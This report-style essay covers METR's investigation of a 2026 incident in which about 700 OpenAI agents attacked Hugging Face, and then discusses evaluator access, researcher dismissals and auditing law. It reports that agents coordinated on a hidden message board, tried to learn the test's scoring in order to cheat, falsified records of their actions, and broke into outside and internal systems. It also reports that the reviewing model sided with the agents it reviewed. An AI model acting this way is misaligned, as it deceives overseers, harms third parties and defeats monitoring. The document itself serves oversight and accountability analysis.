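METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had a task that was impossible to complete honestly. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. They also worked on ways to falsify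 the records of their actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have published by itself. The company released its own account on the same day, August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 37 pages, compared with 91 for METR's. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. METR had not seen that document before publication and did not check its claims.

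#### The choice of data

The first set of transcripts shows how much an audit depends on who selects the evidence. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a sensible way to study the attack but a poor way to learn how many agents used the message board without attacking anybody. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

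METR then tested the coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The check is a good one, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. An employee who helped assemble them could have said whether anything was missing from both.

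Three people also could not have read the material in six days. If the average transcript ran to 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. METR therefore relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the model's share of the activity at roughly 5 percent. METR found that the model often sided with the agents it was reviewing. It did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

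#### What METR could not examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Nearly all the data covered July 7 to 13, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers too.

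OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had included more than 100. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

In a letter demanding fuller answers from OpenAI by September 15, Representative Greg Casar quoted METR's statement that whether there was a broader pattern remained an open question. Koch and two co-authors list other incidents that have since become public, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety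 agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but a court can order OpenAI to produce records that METR could only request.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. On September 12, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Koch, the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

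OpenAI fired three safety researchers after searching for the source of an article in The Information about its model Astra. The company said at first that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. By the researchers' accounts, it gave each of them a different reason.

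Korbak learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, he writes that the company told him orally it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

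Balesni had been working on a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the researchers' joint letter, he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

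Wang's case concerned an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting, she says in a post quoted by the Financial Express. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and her phone kept mixing the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

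#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its other oversight groups. They denied being the source of the article or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts were allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with other safety organisations.

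OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

OpenAI announced the terms on November 16, so the dismissals did not end its work with METR, as Korbak had feared they might. But all three researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" (quoted in the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access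 and had asked his colleagues why the auditors had to do so.

#### What outsiders can check

Anyone can confirm the sequence of events and compare the public statements, but the evidence needed to decide between the two accounts is private.

| Disputed or unconfirmed point | What would help to settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang had asked IT to remove her access before she opened the email | Her dated requests and her message to the executive | OpenAI, and Wang if she kept copies |
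| Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job | The messages, and any instructions he had about them | OpenAI and METR, except for messages that have disappeared |
| Balesni's managers knew what he shared | The material itself, and the managers' recollections | OpenAI and the recipients |
| None of the three gave The Information its story | The identity of its source | The reporter, who has good reason not to say |
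| The breach went beyond what the letter described | The findings of the investigation | OpenAI |

Both accounts could be partly true. Wang could have opened the email innocently while Korbak sent METR something he should not have. The phrase "accessing and handling" is broad enough to cover all three cases, and the explanations could differ because the conduct differed. It is equally possible that the company wanted three critics gone and looked for something against each.

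The most useful point to check may be whether the policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers wrote that the company was developing its procedures during the investigation because nothing like it had happened before. OpenAI could publish the rules that applied in August, and their dates, without revealing anything private about the researchers. The company's case would be stronger if those rules told staff which channels to use with METR, and much weaker if OpenAI wrote them in September. The Safety and Security Committee could also have an outside lawyer read the file and report only on whether such rules existed and whether each person had broken them.

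### Where working with an evaluator ends and leaking begins

A person who gives an evaluator what the company has agreed to share is not leaking, but a useful evaluator also asks questions nobody foresaw. METR's agreement excluded any broader pattern, yet several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had already described this in a public talk, so it is hard to object to the researchers' disclosure. Without the talk, some managers might have considered the same remark helpful context and others a breach of confidence.

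Three arrangements would let an employee know the answer beforehand:

- **Written permission.** A document names the evaluator, the subject and the dates, and someone with the authority to approve it signs it. An oral "help them with whatever they need" is worth little after a dispute begins.
- **Defined contacts.** Each side lists who may talk to whom, and the company provides a channel that keeps the messages. The record then protects an honest employee as well as the company, which is an advantage over disappearing messages.
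- **A record of what staff may share.** The company sorts information into what staff may give freely (such as test results and incident dates), what they must ask about (such as training methods) and what they may never share (such as users' conversations). It answers requests within, say, two working days, and the evaluator may publish the fact that it refused.

For example, an engineer who sends a failed test result to a named contact through the agreed channel is doing her job, even if the result embarrasses her managers. If she sends a diagram of the model's design from a private account, she has leaked it, and the company can fairly discipline her even if she meant well.

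An engineer may know that somebody removed 200 transcripts before the company gave its data to the evaluator. That information would be very valuable to the evaluator, but a manager who removed the transcripts would not list it among the things employees may share. The California and proposed federal protections also don't clearly cover an employee who reports it to a private evaluator. The agreement should therefore let any employee tell the evaluator, without asking first, that evidence is missing or false. Employees can do this without revealing the model's design.

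A complete log of conversations would defeat the purpose of that rule by giving the company a list of suspects. If METR had published such a claim in August, OpenAI would have begun looking for the source among the nine researchers METR spoke to. An evaluator can protect the source by interviewing all 30 members of a team in private for 20 minutes each and asking everyone whether anything is missing. Managers would know that all 30 had talked, but not what any of them had said.

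### Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, and OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed a month later. Anthropic's terms below come from its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's terms come from its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the NPR story, and Apollo's terms as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

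| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Different for each assessor, within an agreed scope, and without the company's Slack messages |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI does not approve. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
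| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out. Apollo and Transluce can say how this affects their conclusions |
| Blocking or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |

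METR has the better terms at Anthropic, but Anthropic's other evaluators do not get them. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is in that tier. Transluce has more control over its report on OpenAI than SecureBio has over its review.

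OpenAI's agreements also cover less ground. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The insiders who complained about shortened testing said OpenAI had failed to keep them. Anthropic lists checking a company's safety commitments among the things embedded evaluators can do.

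Short agreements give a company another kind of control. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, and Apollo has four months. If OpenAI dislikes the results, it can decline to renew an agreement instead of ending it early, though Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Anthropic's commitment is also voluntary, and the White House accord is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words, so METR probably could not insist on staying at Anthropic either.

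#### Private conversations

The rules about talking to staff matter most to an insider with something to report. If an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo without the company's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A tester who wanted to report a deleted result would lose her anonymity with her employer before she could describe the result. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to additional staff, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

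Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring corroboration is reasonable because an employee can be wrong, but relying on the company to provide it is less reasonable when the employee is accusing the company. If the tester says that a manager dropped a test because of bad results, OpenAI can decline to confirm this, and Apollo can then publish only that OpenAI declined. To publish the accusation itself, Apollo would need the test records, which again depends on the access it has negotiated.

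Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where an assessor could see what staff tell each other when they are not preparing an answer. OpenAI could object that staff also discuss pay, illness and quarrels with colleagues there. Searching only the channels of the teams under assessment would meet much of that objection.

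The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. Encouraging staff to treat evaluators as colleagues doesn't guarantee privacy, and employees know that a colleague may tell a manager what they said. A written promise that Anthropic won't ask METR who said what would help more.

### California's laws on AI auditors

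Companies and assessors can call an assessment independent without meeting an agreed standard. California has begun to write such a standard. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 instructs California's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency judges to have the expertise and methods to evaluate the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria. AB 1405 requires the same agency to create a registry of AI auditors, who should be objective and independent of the company they assess.

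The agency will have to decide what counts as independence in existing cases. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce employees who work on its premises, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to keep out an assessor known for asking awkward questions. Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays. Its refusal suggests that it values its independence, but an auditor that the audited company might buy has an obvious conflict of interest. The registry may at least let an insider find out who an auditor is before trusting them.

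### The objection that auditors depend on the companies

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and both expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, in announcing the work, acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation and said it considers pooled or government funding better.

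Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and a similar sum for other work there, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of outside directors, though companies still pay for the audits. OpenAI could copy the change in hiring by letting its Safety and Security Committee choose the assessors.

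METR avoids part of the problem because it relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies. It did use about $400,000 worth of free computing, but only for the Hugging Face investigation itself. Its need to be invited is a more serious problem. METR stands by its conclusions, but writes that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. This unusually candid admission is stronger evidence for the objection than anything METR's critics have produced.

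Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The argument is right about full independence, but a dependent auditor can still find problems. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in the month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, when the company had good reason to want a quiet review. OpenAI engaged METR again after the 91-page report. Both facts are evidence against the idea that METR softens its criticism, although OpenAI also kept the new assignment narrow.

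Even if a government fund paid for every assessment, outside auditors would still depend on the company to decide which systems to open. The redactions to METR's findings on acceleration show this dependence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made the findings harder for others to check, but said that full details could give competitors a road map for going faster. He may be right, but readers can't tell without seeing the redacted details. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents without a company's invitation.

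Assessors can discourage refusals by publishing them, as Transluce plans to do. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so at least a few people with authority over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. The committee will still not know about a file that nobody mentioned to Transluce, but an OpenAI engineer who reads the published list of requests may notice that the file is missing.
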